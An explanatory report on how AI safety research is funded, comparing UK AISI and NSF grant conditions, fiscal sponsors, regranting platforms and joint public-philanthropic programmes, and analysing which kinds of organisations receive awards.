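A six-month-old non-profit with £25,000 in the bank would run out of money during the second month and be £15,000 short by the end of that month. It could ask a donor for a loan or delay hiring, although a slower start could put its milestones at risk. A bank might refuse to lend to an organisation with no annual accounts, and loan interest does not obviously fit any of AISI's eligible cost categories.

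If a philanthropic funder paid the same £240,000 in advance, the non-profit would have no shortfall. Two payments of £120,000 would work equally well, as long as the second arrived before month seven. The non-profit could sign employment contracts on the day the money arrived.

AISI says it may make one payment in advance "in exceptional circumstances, depending on need". An advance of £40,000 would cover the whole shortfall in the table. But AISI decides case by case, and an applicant with little money has to show enough need to justify an advance without appearing financially unstable.

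Foreign recipients also bear exchange-rate risk. AISI converts their budgets into pounds at the exchange rate on the day they apply, and pays in pounds. If the pound then fell by 5% against the recipient's currency, a £240,000 grant would lose the equivalent of £12,000 in purchasing power. AISI does not allow a contingency fund to cover such losses.

US federal grants are more generous about paying in advance. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) states that a recipient "must be paid in advance" if it maintains, or is willing to maintain, adequate financial systems and written procedures that keep the time between receiving and spending the money short. A new organisation can therefore qualify, unless the agency has judged it a risk and pays it by reimbursement instead. The recipient can draw only what it needs in the near future, not the whole grant.

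The American non-profit would therefore find it harder to prepare for an NSF grant than for an AISI grant, but easier to pay its staff once it had the NSF grant.

### What donors ask for

Philanthropic funders usually ask for less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) requires no reports of its own. Schmidt Sciences wants a yearly report, which is much less work than AISI's monthly claims and milestone reports.

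Donors' budget terms can be less generous than the government's. If a £240,000 project includes £180,000 of salaries, AISI's simple option allows another £36,000 for overheads. The US default rate would allow about £31,000 if every direct cost qualified, and Schmidt Sciences' cap would allow £24,000. But if the project spent more on computing and only £100,000 on salaries, AISI's option would allow £20,000, less than Schmidt Sciences would pay.

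Donors can ask for less paperwork partly because they have other ways to assess applicants. SFF, for example, relies heavily on the judgement of individuals it trusts. This is quicker, and it suits researchers whose work those individuals already know. An applicant without such contacts may find a formal check fairer, since anyone with the right documents can pass it.

### The case for the conditions

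Government officials who fund a dishonest applicant lose money that taxpayers were required to pay, while a donor loses their own. Officials also have to explain to legislators and auditors where the money went. Without a record of each cost, they could not show whether a project failed because of bad luck or fraud.

Payment in arrears also limits how much the public can lose. If the non-profit collapsed three months into the £240,000 project, AISI would have paid only for work already done. A funder that had paid everything in advance would have to recover up to £180,000 from an insolvent organisation.

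There is little evidence on how much fraud these conditions prevent in AI safety research. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government $233–521 billion a year, but the estimate covers all federal spending, including benefits and pandemic relief. If recorded fraud among research grants were low, that could mean either that the checks work or that they are unnecessary.

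There is better evidence that administration takes up researchers' time. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US agencies and research institutions, principal investigators of federal grants estimated that administrative requirements took up about 44% of their research time on those projects. The estimate was about 42% in the partnership's 2005 and 2012 surveys.

That figure includes writing proposals and following ethics and safety rules, so financial conditions account for only part of it. The researchers also estimated it themselves. They worked at institutions that already had federal grants and staff to manage them, so the survey is a poor guide to the burden on a three-person non-profit. The survey also doesn't show how much time the researchers would have saved with philanthropic money, since donors want proposals and reports too.

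Compliance is likely to take a larger share of a small organisation's grant, because many of the costs are fixed. If a part-time bookkeeper and accounting software cost $15,000 a year, they would use up a quarter of a $60,000 grant but only 1.5% of a $1 million one. This is a good reason to relax the conditions for small grants and keep them strict for large ones. If AISI advanced £40,000, it could lose at most that amount, which a government can bear much more easily than a new non-profit can.

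US rules already allow lighter terms in some cases. The cost principles in the eCFR exempt fellowships from the usual cost rules, which helps to explain how NSF can accept individual applicants for its postdoctoral fellowships. Most of those rules also do not apply to a "fixed amount award", where the agency agrees a price in advance for defined work. The recipient does not have to account for each cost and can keep the difference if it completes the work for less than the agreed price.

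## Fiscal sponsors and host institutions

An independent researcher who cannot receive a grant directly can ask an eligible organisation to receive it for them. Suppose a researcher in the US wants $80,000 for a year's work on detecting sabotage by AI agents. A donor agrees to fund it, but the money is in a donor-advised fund, which cannot pay individuals without incurring a penalty tax. The researcher could find a fiscal sponsor, apply through a regranting platform, take a university post or work as a consultant on someone else's grant.

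### From the funder to the researcher

A researcher who uses a fiscal sponsor first signs an agreement with it (SFF requires this before an individual applies). The donor-advised fund then makes its grant to the sponsor, which is the legal recipient and signs any grant agreement. The sponsor deducts its fee, pays the researcher and the project's bills, and accounts for the spending. The sponsor and the project's leaders usually share the reporting. TSNE, a long-established sponsor in Boston, leads on financial reports while the project's leaders lead on progress reports, according to its *Fiscal Sponsorship FAQs*.

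The sponsor must have real control over the money. If it only forwards $80,000 to a person the donor picked, the IRS could treat the payment as a grant from the donor-advised fund to that person. The sponsor therefore needs the power to refuse a project or stop paying for it, even when the funder wants to fund it.

### Joining the charity or staying separate

US sponsors classify their arrangements by letter, following a 1993 book by the lawyer Gregory Colvin. *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire, 2023) surveyed 100 sponsors and found that 72% offered Model A and 68% offered Model C, with many offering both.

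Under Model A, the project becomes part of the sponsoring charity. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* explains that the sponsor legally owns the project's assets, owes its debts and employs its staff, so the "fee" is an internal charge. The researcher becomes a salaried employee, often with health insurance. Superbloom (2026), a US non-profit that sponsors other projects, accepts full legal liability for what a Model A project does. It also owns the project's intellectual property unless a written agreement provides otherwise. A researcher who plans to build monitoring software should settle who owns it before writing any code, or they may need the sponsor's permission to take it elsewhere.

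Under Model C, the project stays separate from the sponsor and receives a grant from it. The researcher might form a small company to receive the grant. The project files its own tax return and manages its own employees, according to the law firm Venable (2021). It normally owns its work and is liable for its own mistakes, though the sponsor must still make sure the money serves a charitable purpose.

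Model C leaves more work to the project, so it tends to cost less. In the survey, sponsors that offered only Model C charged 6–8%, and those that offered only Model A charged 8–12%. Model C would suit a three-person group that already has a company and a bookkeeper. The lone researcher would probably prefer Model A, which provides an employer and payroll, but they would have to follow the charity's policies on hiring, spending and travel. Sponsors differ in how much they intervene, and Northeastern Law (2025) advises projects to consider this when choosing a sponsor.

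### Regranting platforms

Manifund, a US public charity, gives budgets to "regrantors", experts in a field who choose whom to fund. Its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Researchers can also post public proposals for any donor to support.

A donor-advised fund can pay Manifund because Manifund is a charity, and Manifund can then make its own grant to an individual. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* argues that many of the best grants go to independent researchers and early-stage groups without charitable status. Manifund offers to handle the legal and payment work.

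The researcher would not become an employee. Under Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, they pay their own taxes and return any money left at the end. Manifund can still decline the grant after they sign, because it makes its final decision later. They also indemnify Manifund, meaning they cover its losses if their project leads to a legal claim. If the researcher's testing tool damaged a company's systems and the company sued Manifund, the researcher could have to pay. Under Model A, the sponsor would normally face that claim itself.

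The agreement also requires the researcher to make funded research public and gives Manifund a licence to publish it. This suits most safety research but could be a problem for someone whose results show how an AI agent can evade monitoring. Manifund also publishes the details of its grants, and has recommended other funders for grants that should stay private.

In 2026, Manifund began letting donors with at least $50,000 choose grants themselves. These donors give money to a charity and then recommend who should receive it, much as they would with a donor-advised fund. Pending federal regulations on donor-advised funds could therefore stop Manifund from using these donors' accounts to pay individuals.

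### University posts and consultancies

A university that employs the researcher can sign the grant agreement, provide insurance and manage government money. It will usually own any inventions. The researcher has to persuade a department to appoint them, which can take months. The university's overheads may also be much higher than a sponsor's fee unless the funder caps them.

An honorary or visiting title may not be enough to qualify for funding. A fund at the University of Edinburgh's Usher Institute requires the project lead to be based at the institution that submits the application. Many visiting researchers also lack the employment contract that AISI requires.

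Some academics who are already eligible for grants through their employer still use an outside charity to spend money more quickly. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US public charity, has offered selected university researchers free help with things that are hard to arrange through a university. BERI gives buying equipment and hiring experts as examples.

As a consultant, the researcher would do defined work for an organisation that already has a grant. NSF bars unaffiliated individuals from submitting proposals, but a university with NSF funding could still hire the researcher this way. The researcher would invoice the university and have no contract with NSF. This arrangement could work well for two months of model evaluations, but not for a year of work on the researcher's own ideas.

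The table shows the usual position under each arrangement, although a contract can change most of it.

| Arrangement | Signs with the funder | Employs the researcher | Owns the results | Bears most legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Model C sponsor | Sponsor | The project, if it is a company | The project | The project |
| Manifund grant | Manifund | Nobody | Researcher, with a licence to Manifund | Researcher |
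| University post | University | University | University, though academics often keep copyright in papers | University |
| Consultancy | Organisation with the grant | Nobody | Depends on the contract | Organisation with the grant, except for the consultant's own errors |

### What remains of $80,000

Several sponsors specialise in AI safety or nearby fields. Ashgro, a US public charity, generally offers Model A sponsorship to AI safety projects. Its clients include independent researchers, and it can work with projects in most countries. Its *FAQs* give a typical fee of 5–10% of a project's revenue. Ashgro had projects in SFF's 2025 grant round, and the *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, still listed it in spring 2026.

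Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, sponsors new organisations through a programme that was accepting enquiries in 2026. Its fees typically start at 14%, according to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*. Convergence Analysis offers sponsorship for about 7% of what a project spends, according to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. Manifund's *Ways to give* states that the platform takes 5% of donations. BERI also sponsors projects but lists no fee on its home page. It has spent more than $33 million on its programmes since 2017.

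| Organisation | Published fee | Left from $80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% of revenue | $72,000–76,000 |
| Rethink Priorities | Typically from 14% | About $68,800 or less |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | About $74,800, but the project is too small |
| Manifund | 5% of donations | $76,000 |

Convergence Analysis requires projects to spend at least $100,000 a year, so it would not accept this project. The Rethink Priorities figure assumes that the fee applies to the whole grant. If the donor paid Manifund's 5% fee on top of the grant, the researcher could receive $80,000, minus any bank charges.

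Taxes also reduce what the researcher receives. US employers pay Social Security and Medicare taxes of 7.65% on wages, and under Model A this comes out of the project's money. If Ashgro charged 5% and the rest went toward employing the researcher, the remaining $76,000 would cover a salary of about $70,600 and $5,400 in employer's tax. The researcher would pay another $5,400 as an employee, leaving about $65,200 before income tax.

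With $76,000 from Manifund, the researcher might owe about $10,700 in self-employment tax, depending on how the IRS classified the grant. That would leave about $65,300, almost the same amount. At Rethink Priorities' 14%, an employee would have about $59,000 left. Health insurance, computing and travel would reduce all these figures.

Rethink Priorities provides more for its higher fee. Its staff can run hiring rounds, organise events and help to obtain visas, and by the end of 2025 they had made 32 successful visa applications. A five-person start-up might save months by using these services, but a lone researcher who needs only payroll would be paying for help they don't use. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, started as a project sponsored by Rethink Priorities and later left.

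A funder's limit on indirect costs can also rule out a sponsor. Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs at 10%, which would allow $8,000 on an $80,000 award. A sponsor's 14% fee would exceed that by $3,200 if Schmidt Sciences counted the fee as an indirect cost, as it probably would.

### Public money through a sponsor

A sponsor makes it much easier to receive philanthropic money but is less useful for government grants. A charity that accepts a federal award for a project takes on all the registration, record-keeping and audit duties itself. Under Model A, the project's federal spending also counts towards the charity's audit threshold, so one large project could trigger an audit of the whole organisation.

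Some sponsors do handle government money. In Petkeviciute and colleagues' survey, 46 sponsors reported a total of $576 million in government funding for their projects. The average was $12.5 million per sponsor, but the median was only about $540,000, so a few large sponsors managed most of the money. The total includes all government funding, and the federal share may be much smaller.

Other sponsors charge extra for government grants or consider them case by case. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Directory facts* reports that 55 of its 376 sponsors charge up to 15% or more, usually for projects with government funding. Raft Foundation, a US sponsor, considers each government grant individually and typically raises its percentage because of the extra reporting.

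An agency may also object to sponsorship itself. The National Endowment for the Arts' *Fiscal Sponsorship* bars ineligible groups from applying to the federal agency through a sponsor. They can take part in an eligible organisation's project only if that organisation is involved in the work, for example by co-producing it. At NSF, a sponsor would have to qualify as an applicant, and a charity that mainly does payroll and bookkeeping might struggle to show a direct link to research.

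A Model A sponsor could in principle have met AISI's requirement that the host employ the lead applicant, but it would have needed enough cash to pay the researcher until AISI reimbursed it. Petkeviciute and colleagues found that 22% of sponsors had less than a month's cash and another 26% had one to three months' worth. Many could not comfortably wait for a late payment, especially if they sponsored several projects on the same terms.

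### When a sponsor says no

By the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest in sponsorship and supported 15 projects, or about one in 13. It may not have rejected all the others, because some may have failed to raise money or found another sponsor. Sponsors across the US seem less selective. Those in the 2023 survey took on 1,944 new projects in a year and turned away 897. But only 14% of the sponsors contacted took part, and many of them work in fields such as the arts, where projects can be simpler to manage.

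When a sponsor refuses a project, it is often just too busy. In the survey, 28% of sponsors had temporarily stopped taking new projects, and most of those cited a lack of capacity. Convergence Analysis promises an answer within two weeks of a first call, but warns that refusals are often due to limited capacity. A good researcher may therefore have to ask several sponsors.

Small projects are at a disadvantage because they take nearly as much administration as larger ones. Convergence Analysis would earn about $5,200 from an $80,000 grant, which would not pay for much of an accountant's time. From late January to the end of May 2026, Raft Foundation reviewed new projects only if they had annual budgets of at least $150,000, according to its *How we work*. Manifund can handle much smaller sums, such as the $7,200 that one of its regrantors gave Rob Long in 2023 for five weeks of research on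 AI consciousness.

Finding a sponsor before finding a funder can also be hard. Convergence Analysis looks for projects with "strong funding prospects", which are hard to show when a researcher has no funder yet and only plans to apply to SFF.

Charity law also limits what sponsored projects can do. Ashgro can host non-partisan policy research, but it cannot support election candidates and can do only limited lobbying. A group that mainly campaigns for AI legislation would do better with a social welfare organisation as its sponsor. A Model A sponsor might refuse a risky technical project because the sponsor could be liable if an experiment went wrong.

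### When a sponsor closes

The Open Collective Foundation (OCF) was a US charity that sponsored more than 600 groups. On 28 February 2024, it announced that it would dissolve at the end of the year. In *ANNOUNCEMENT*, Strode (2024) explained that OCF had tripled in size during the COVID-19 pandemic without building the systems to support that growth.

Open Collective Foundation told its collectives by email that its business model could not sustain its complex services and the fees it paid to the company that ran its software. It had stopped accepting new collectives in late 2023 while it looked for a solution, but concluded that it could not afford the necessary changes.

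The collectives had 16 days before OCF stopped accepting donations on 15 March. They could have employees until 30 June, and had until 30 September to spend their money or transfer it to another charity or sponsor. A researcher on OCF's payroll would have lost their job after four months, even with $50,000 left to pay their salary. Someone whose work visa depended on OCF would also have needed a new employer.

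The researcher could not have taken the $50,000, because it belonged to OCF and had to stay in charitable use. They would have needed another sponsor to accept the project before the September deadline, while hundreds of other groups were also looking. *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* (Acuay and Westdijk, 2024) reported in October that many collectives had found a new host or formed their own charities, but that many others had to stop operating. It did not give numbers for either group.

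This was an orderly closure, with seven months to move the money. A sponsor that suddenly ran out of cash might give its projects much less time, and they could have to compete with its creditors.

OCF's problems are a reason not to choose a sponsor on price alone. In the 2023 survey, about half of the sponsors with annual expenses under $10 million did not recover the full cost of sponsorship. A 5% fee saves the researcher $4,000 compared with a 10% fee, but only if the sponsor can afford to keep operating at that price. A researcher can reasonably ask a sponsor how many months of reserves it has and whether it covers its costs. The agreement should specify how the project can move to another charity and who keeps the software and data if it does.

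A Manifund grant carries less of this risk once the researcher has received the money, because they could keep using it to fund their work even if Manifund closed halfway through the year.

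## Programmes that combine public and philanthropic money

Private donors sometimes give money to a government agency's research programme. Applicants may have to meet the agency's eligibility rules, the donor's, or both. NSF ran such a programme for AI safety in 2023 and 2024, and AISI opened another in 2025.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF ran *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* in partnership with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Good Ventures Foundation. The programme supported research on machine learning systems that stay safe in conditions their designers did not foresee, such as a flooded road for a self-driving car. According to the 2023 call for proposals, NSF planned to award $20 million, split equally between two fiscal years.

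It expected to make about nine awards a year: up to five Foundation projects, worth at most $800,000 each over three years, and up to four Synergy projects, worth between $800,001 and $1.5 million each over four years. If all nine received the maximum for their type, they would cost $10 million. Synergy teams had to plan experiments on an actual system, so the larger awards suited groups that already had access to robots, vehicles or similar equipment.

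Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to research projects. Good Ventures paid for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, so the $5 million was probably the two donors' joint contribution. If so, NSF supplied the other $15 million, or three-quarters of the total.

Only US universities and US research non-profits could apply. This was stricter than NSF's general policy, which allows it to fund companies in some circumstances, and much stricter than the law required of the donors. Good Ventures could have used the same $5 million to fund a company or a foreign research group directly, as long as it made the checks that tax law requires.

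People outside the eligible organisations could still play a smaller part. The examples in NSF's instructions for listing project staff include paid consultants and unpaid collaborators from companies. An independent researcher could presumably have worked as a consultant on a university's project, but NSF let each consultant join only one proposal per deadline.

Federal conditions also applied to the donors' share, which was probably a quarter of the programme's funding. For example, the call included a standard clause, covering all funding under the programme, that required any iron, steel, manufactured products and construction materials used in a project to be made in the US.

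Universities may have preferred NSF's terms because NSF set no special limit on indirect costs, so a university could charge its usual rate. If that rate is 50% of direct costs, about $267,000 of an $800,000 award goes to indirect costs. Under a cap like the one at Schmidt Sciences, only $80,000 could, which would leave about $187,000 more for research.

### What the donors gave up

NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. This protected applicants from competing against teams with personal connections at one of the donors. The ban did not cover researchers who already had grants from the donors.

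NSF ran the review and made every award decision, and the donors had no vote on the proposals. NSF let them observe the review process and see the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews without the reviewers' names. It also shared information with them from the projects' annual and final reports.

The donors probably had more influence on the programme's subject. NSF described the programme as building on the joint goals of all three partners. It set a fairly narrow scope, excluding research on defending systems against deliberate attack and projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better accuracy.

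A donor had good reasons to accept this arrangement. For each dollar it gave, about three more went to a field it wanted to support. The donor could also use NSF's reviewers instead of hiring its own, and reach professors who watched for NSF calls for proposals but had never heard of Open Philanthropy. However, it could not use this money to fund the independent researchers, start-ups and foreign groups that NSF excluded.

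In the first year, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, slightly more than it had planned. All the recipients it named were universities or university research institutes. The last deadline passed in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

### The Alignment Project's coalition

AISI's Alignment Project had many more funders. The government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) lists public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. It also names AI companies, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and investors such as the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

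AISI set the same entry rules for all applicants, but according to its guidance, each funder could score the full applications by its own criteria. An applicant therefore had to pass AISI's eligibility check and appeal to at least one funder with money to give. NSF's donors could not choose between applications in this way.

The terms also depended on who paid. AISI recommended that projects last 4 to 6 months if it funded them directly, but 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. A six-month project leaves little time to recruit, so it suits an existing team. AISI also warned that restrictions on publishing results could vary with the funder. Applicants could not know which funder they would get, so they had to write their proposals without knowing all the conditions.

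### Academic institutions and their employees

AISI relied on each country's main research funder to define an academic institution. This meant it did not have to assess hundreds of foreign universities itself, but it also applied other governments' eligibility rules to a programme that included private money. Even an American museum could count as an academic institution under this definition, because NSF can fund independent museums and research laboratories. A university in a country without a national research agency might be unable to show that it met the definition, although it could perhaps apply as a non-profit.

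AISI required the host to employ the lead applicant for the whole project. This excluded most PhD students, because British and American universities usually treat them as students rather than employees, even when they do research full-time and receive a stipend. Universities in the Netherlands and much of Scandinavia commonly employ their doctoral researchers, who could therefore have led projects.

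The rule could also affect people with ordinary jobs. A postdoctoral researcher with eight months left on a contract would have needed an extension before leading a one-year project.

This inconvenienced PhD students but did not exclude them, because a shortlisted team could name an employed colleague as lead applicant instead. The student still had to find a supervisor or colleague willing to lead, and the grant would be in that person's name. The grant could pay for the student's work on the project but not for a full four-year PhD.

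### Host organisations for independent researchers

When AISI opened applications on 30 July 2025, the employment rule seemed to exclude independent researchers as well. In its first answers to applicants, AISI offered no alternative for people without an employment contract. Its application guidance was less clear, because it gave "independent researcher" as an example of an applicant's organisational status.

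At AISI's webinar for applicants on 11 August, someone asked what unaffiliated researchers should do if they wanted to leave a company to work on alignment. In a document published two days later, AISI answered that independent researchers were welcome to apply and would "usually be paired with a sponsoring organisation" to receive and manage the grant. Elsewhere in the document, it said only that it might match researchers with a host and would decide case by case.

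AISI offered to help independent researchers find a sponsor, which is much more than most are offered. The Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call and SFF both leave them to find their own. AISI's help would be especially useful to those with no contacts in the field.

It was still a risky basis for leaving a job, because AISI kept the employment rule in the same document and did not explain how the two fitted together. The researcher could meet the rule if the host hired them for the whole project. If the host only handled the money, it would not be their employer, and AISI would have had to make an exception.

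The Eligibility Statement was also a problem for researchers still waiting for a host, who could not truthfully confirm that they had authority to apply on an organisation's behalf. AISI may have handled such cases privately, but 13 August was also the last day to submit questions, so anyone confused by the new answers had no official way to ask about them in the four weeks before applications closed.

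Someone who had read only the first set of answers might never have learned about the offer.

Hosts had some reason to agree, because only they could claim overheads under the AI Security Institute (AISI) cost guidance. The simplest option was to claim 20% of labour costs, or £12,000 on a researcher's pay of £60,000. That rate is higher than most published fiscal sponsorship fees for AI safety projects. In return, the host had to sign the agreement, pay the bills until AISI reimbursed it and take responsibility for the work. AISI did not limit the number of applications from one host, so a single charity could have supported several researchers.

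An independent researcher could also join another team as a consultant. AISI allowed collaborators who had no affiliation with the host, and the host would pay them from the grant. This avoided the employment rule, but someone else would lead the project.

When AISI announced the awards, it did not say how many independent researchers had applied or how many it had paired with a host. Its offer to pair them with hosts shows that a public agency can accept their proposals without paying them directly, but it is unclear whether the offer helped anyone.

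### Companies and equity investors

Unlike the Challenge Fund, the Alignment Project could invite companies to apply, because some of its other funders were willing to pay them. AISI told companies that "certain funders" would accept their applications, possibly after extra checks, and that the companies might receive venture capital instead of a grant.

Private investment also avoids the UK subsidy limit, because it does not use up any of a company's allowance.

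Unlike a grant, an investment gives the funder a share of the company. Suppose a start-up needs £300,000 to develop a tool for monitoring AI agents, and investors value the business at £2.7 million before their investment. They would receive 10% of the company. The founders would not have to repay the £300,000 if the tool failed, but if the company later sold for £50 million and had issued no more shares, the investors' share would be worth £5 million.

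Venture investors normally need a company to become much more valuable, so they might be interested in one that sells monitoring software, but probably not in one that publishes proofs about the behaviour of AI agents and sells nothing. Both companies were eligible to apply, but the second would have had little chance of funding unless a member of the coalition was willing to give it a grant.

AISI's form asked applicants for their type of organisation, but this answer alone could not show whether an applicant should be considered for a grant or an investment. AISI gave "Limited Company" as an example for companies, but it also told university applicants to choose between limited and non-limited company, and many British charities are limited companies. AISI promised more detail on investments, such as the timing of offers, "in due course", so companies had to decide whether to start an application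 without knowing what share of the business an investor might want.

The table compares who could lead a project in the two programmes.

| Applicant | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| US university | Eligible | Eligible |
| British university | Not eligible | Eligible |
| Non-profit outside the US | Not eligible | Eligible if registered in its own country |
| Company | Not eligible | Could apply, mainly for investment |
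| Independent researcher | Not eligible | Could apply, usually with a host that AISI would help to find |

### From 42 countries to eight

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants, about one in eight, to submit full applications and funded 60 of them. The government said in February 2026 that the 60 projects came from eight countries and that over £27 million was available, or about £450,000 per project.

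AISI accepted applicants of any nationality and organisations from any country, subject to its checks. These figures do not show that strict eligibility rules caused the fall from 42 countries to eight.

Because the Eligibility Statement came first, people who realised they were ineligible had probably dropped out before AISI counted the 800 applications. Any countries that the rules excluded altogether would also be missing from the 42 countries.

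AISI chose the shortlist by applying its five selection criteria to every submission. One criterion, the team's ability to deliver, favours experienced teams, which are more common in countries with large AI research communities.

Chance could also explain much of the fall. AISI has not broken down the applications by country, but only about 7.5% of all applications won. If 34 of the 42 countries had sent one application each and AISI had drawn the winners at random, about 31 of those 34 would have won nothing, even though every applicant was eligible.

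The coalition did not have enough money for all the strong proposals either. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote that he and his team had found about 100 applications very promising but were £13–17 million short of funding them. AISI later announced another £12 million. Funding the 41 shortlisted projects that missed out would have cost about £18 million more, at the average of £450,000 each. Some of them may have failed on merit at the second stage, but a larger budget could well have added a few countries to the list.

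Eligibility may still have had some effect, because AISI could reject applicants over concerns about their finances or registration. Measuring that effect would require AISI to publish how many applications from each country it rejected on those grounds.

### Money from AI companies

Almost half of the extra £12 million came from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy helped to administer. OpenAI said that the money would fund more of the projects that reviewers had already assessed, and that it did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. The grant would cover about 12 projects of average size.

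The dates support part of this claim. AISI published its eligibility rules in July 2025 and set an October deadline for full applications, while OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026. OpenAI therefore joined publicly too late to have changed who could apply, though the dates don't show whether it had a role in the final decisions. OpenAI's statement does not cover the other companies in the coalition. Anthropic was a member from the start, when AISI told applicants that each funder could use its own criteria.

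AISI's guidance for applicants has no equivalent of NSF's ban on donors' employees, but it did say that AISI would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, is on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI says that its advisers guide the programme's direction, and that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The grant is not evidence of favouritism, but AISI could make such cases easier for outsiders to judge by publishing who stepped aside from which decisions.

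### The second round

When UK AISI announced the first awards in February 2026, it said that applications for a second round would open that summer. Its page *Our priority research areas* still gave the same timing in March. By August, AISI had replaced this with a notice that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. There is no sign that it has reopened applications since.

AISI has not explained the change on the programme's page. Some members of the team that ran the project, including Irving, left to start a non-profit now called Resolution. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was leaving for family reasons and did not connect his departure to the second round. Resolution has since received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round,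 but it goes to one organisation that hires researchers, so outside teams cannot apply for it as they could for an AISI grant.

AISI still expects to run "further academic grant programs". If "academic" means that only academic institutions can apply, companies and non-profits would need other sources of funding. Independent researchers would also need to check whether AISI will find them a host, since it offered to do so only for the Alignment Project and has not said whether it will again.

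## How eligibility affects who works in AI safety

Eligibility rules determine who can receive a grant, but they have less influence on who does the research, because someone who is ineligible for one funder's grants may find a way to qualify or get money elsewhere.

### A hypothetical pool of 100 applicants

Suppose 100 people apply to a funder. Of these, 60 work at universities, 25 work at non-profits and 15 are independent researchers. The funder makes ten awards, and every applicant has the same 10% chance of winning one. On average, university applicants would win 6 awards, non-profit applicants 2.5 and independent researchers 1.5.

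If the funder bars the 15 independent researchers, the other 85 applicants each have about an 11.8% chance of funding. But some of the 15 would try to qualify. Suppose five take university posts, four join or set up non-profits, and six give up. The funder then has 94 eligible applicants.

| Rule and response | Universities | Non-profits | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can apply | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
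| Independent researchers barred | 7.1 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Barred, but nine join an institution | 6.9 | 3.1 | 0 |

In the last row, the nine people who joined an institution can expect about one award between them. The rule has cut the original group's expected awards from 1.5 to about 1, although a list of grantees would include no independent researchers. The list also wouldn't show who gave up, or whether the nine had to change their research to suit a new employer.

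If independent researchers were only half as likely to win as everyone else, they would win about 0.8 awards on average without the rule, so barring them would change less. A second funder that accepted individuals would also reduce the rule's effect, because the six who gave up could apply there.

### Who received the money

The table below sorts awards by the type of recipient leading each project. It separates non-profits that receive money in their own name from projects that receive it through another organisation, such as a fiscal sponsor. This is a rough substitute for separating established non-profits from new ones, because award lists rarely give founding dates. Many of the projects funded through another organisation are new, but AI Safety Camp, which uses Ashgro, has run since 2018. "Named researchers" covers awards for one person's or a small team's own work, and programmes that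 carry a researcher's name.

| Awards | Universities | Non-profits paid in their own name | Projects paid through another organisation | Companies | Named researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first year | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AISI's Systemic Safety Grants (19 of 20) | 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alignment Project (9 of 60) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Safety Fund, 2025 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
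| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), 2025 | 3 | 45 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, July 2021 (16 of 18) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Research non-profits could apply to NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, but universities led every project in the first year. The money went beyond a few famous departments. NSF named 15 institutions, including the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University's research institute, and only three appeared in more than one project. The table leaves out the second year's awards.

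The UK AI Security Institute received more than 300 applications for its Systemic Safety Grants from universities, businesses and non-profits, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. Universities led 17 of the 20 winning projects. The Alan Turing Institute, a company called Newton's Tree, and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive (a government body) each led one.

For the Alignment Project, the table covers only the nine awards that the funders and Stanford describe in their announcements. UK AISI highlighted three, one led by economists at Yale and MIT, one by physicists at Stanford and one by the non-profit LawZero. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* adds two more at Stanford. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists the other four, which went to researchers at the universities of Toronto and Alberta.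 Announcements like these probably overstate universities' share, because universities have press offices. If these nine are all among the project's 60 awards, universities could have won anywhere from 13% to 98% of the total. Sorting AISI's full list of awardees would show the actual share.

The AI Safety Fund had the most even mix of recipients. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The five non-profits among them were all founded this decade.

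The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 recommendations worth $34.3 million. Non-profits paid in their own name account for about $20 million, and projects paid through another organisation account for $10.6 million. The three university recommendations total only $582,000. Two more projects, worth $860,000 together, have links to Oxford and Berkeley, but the table does not count them as universities because they receive their money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

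The count of companies is approximate because it relies mostly on legal names. The grants are recommended rather than completed, and more than a quarter of the money depends on the recipient raising matching donations.

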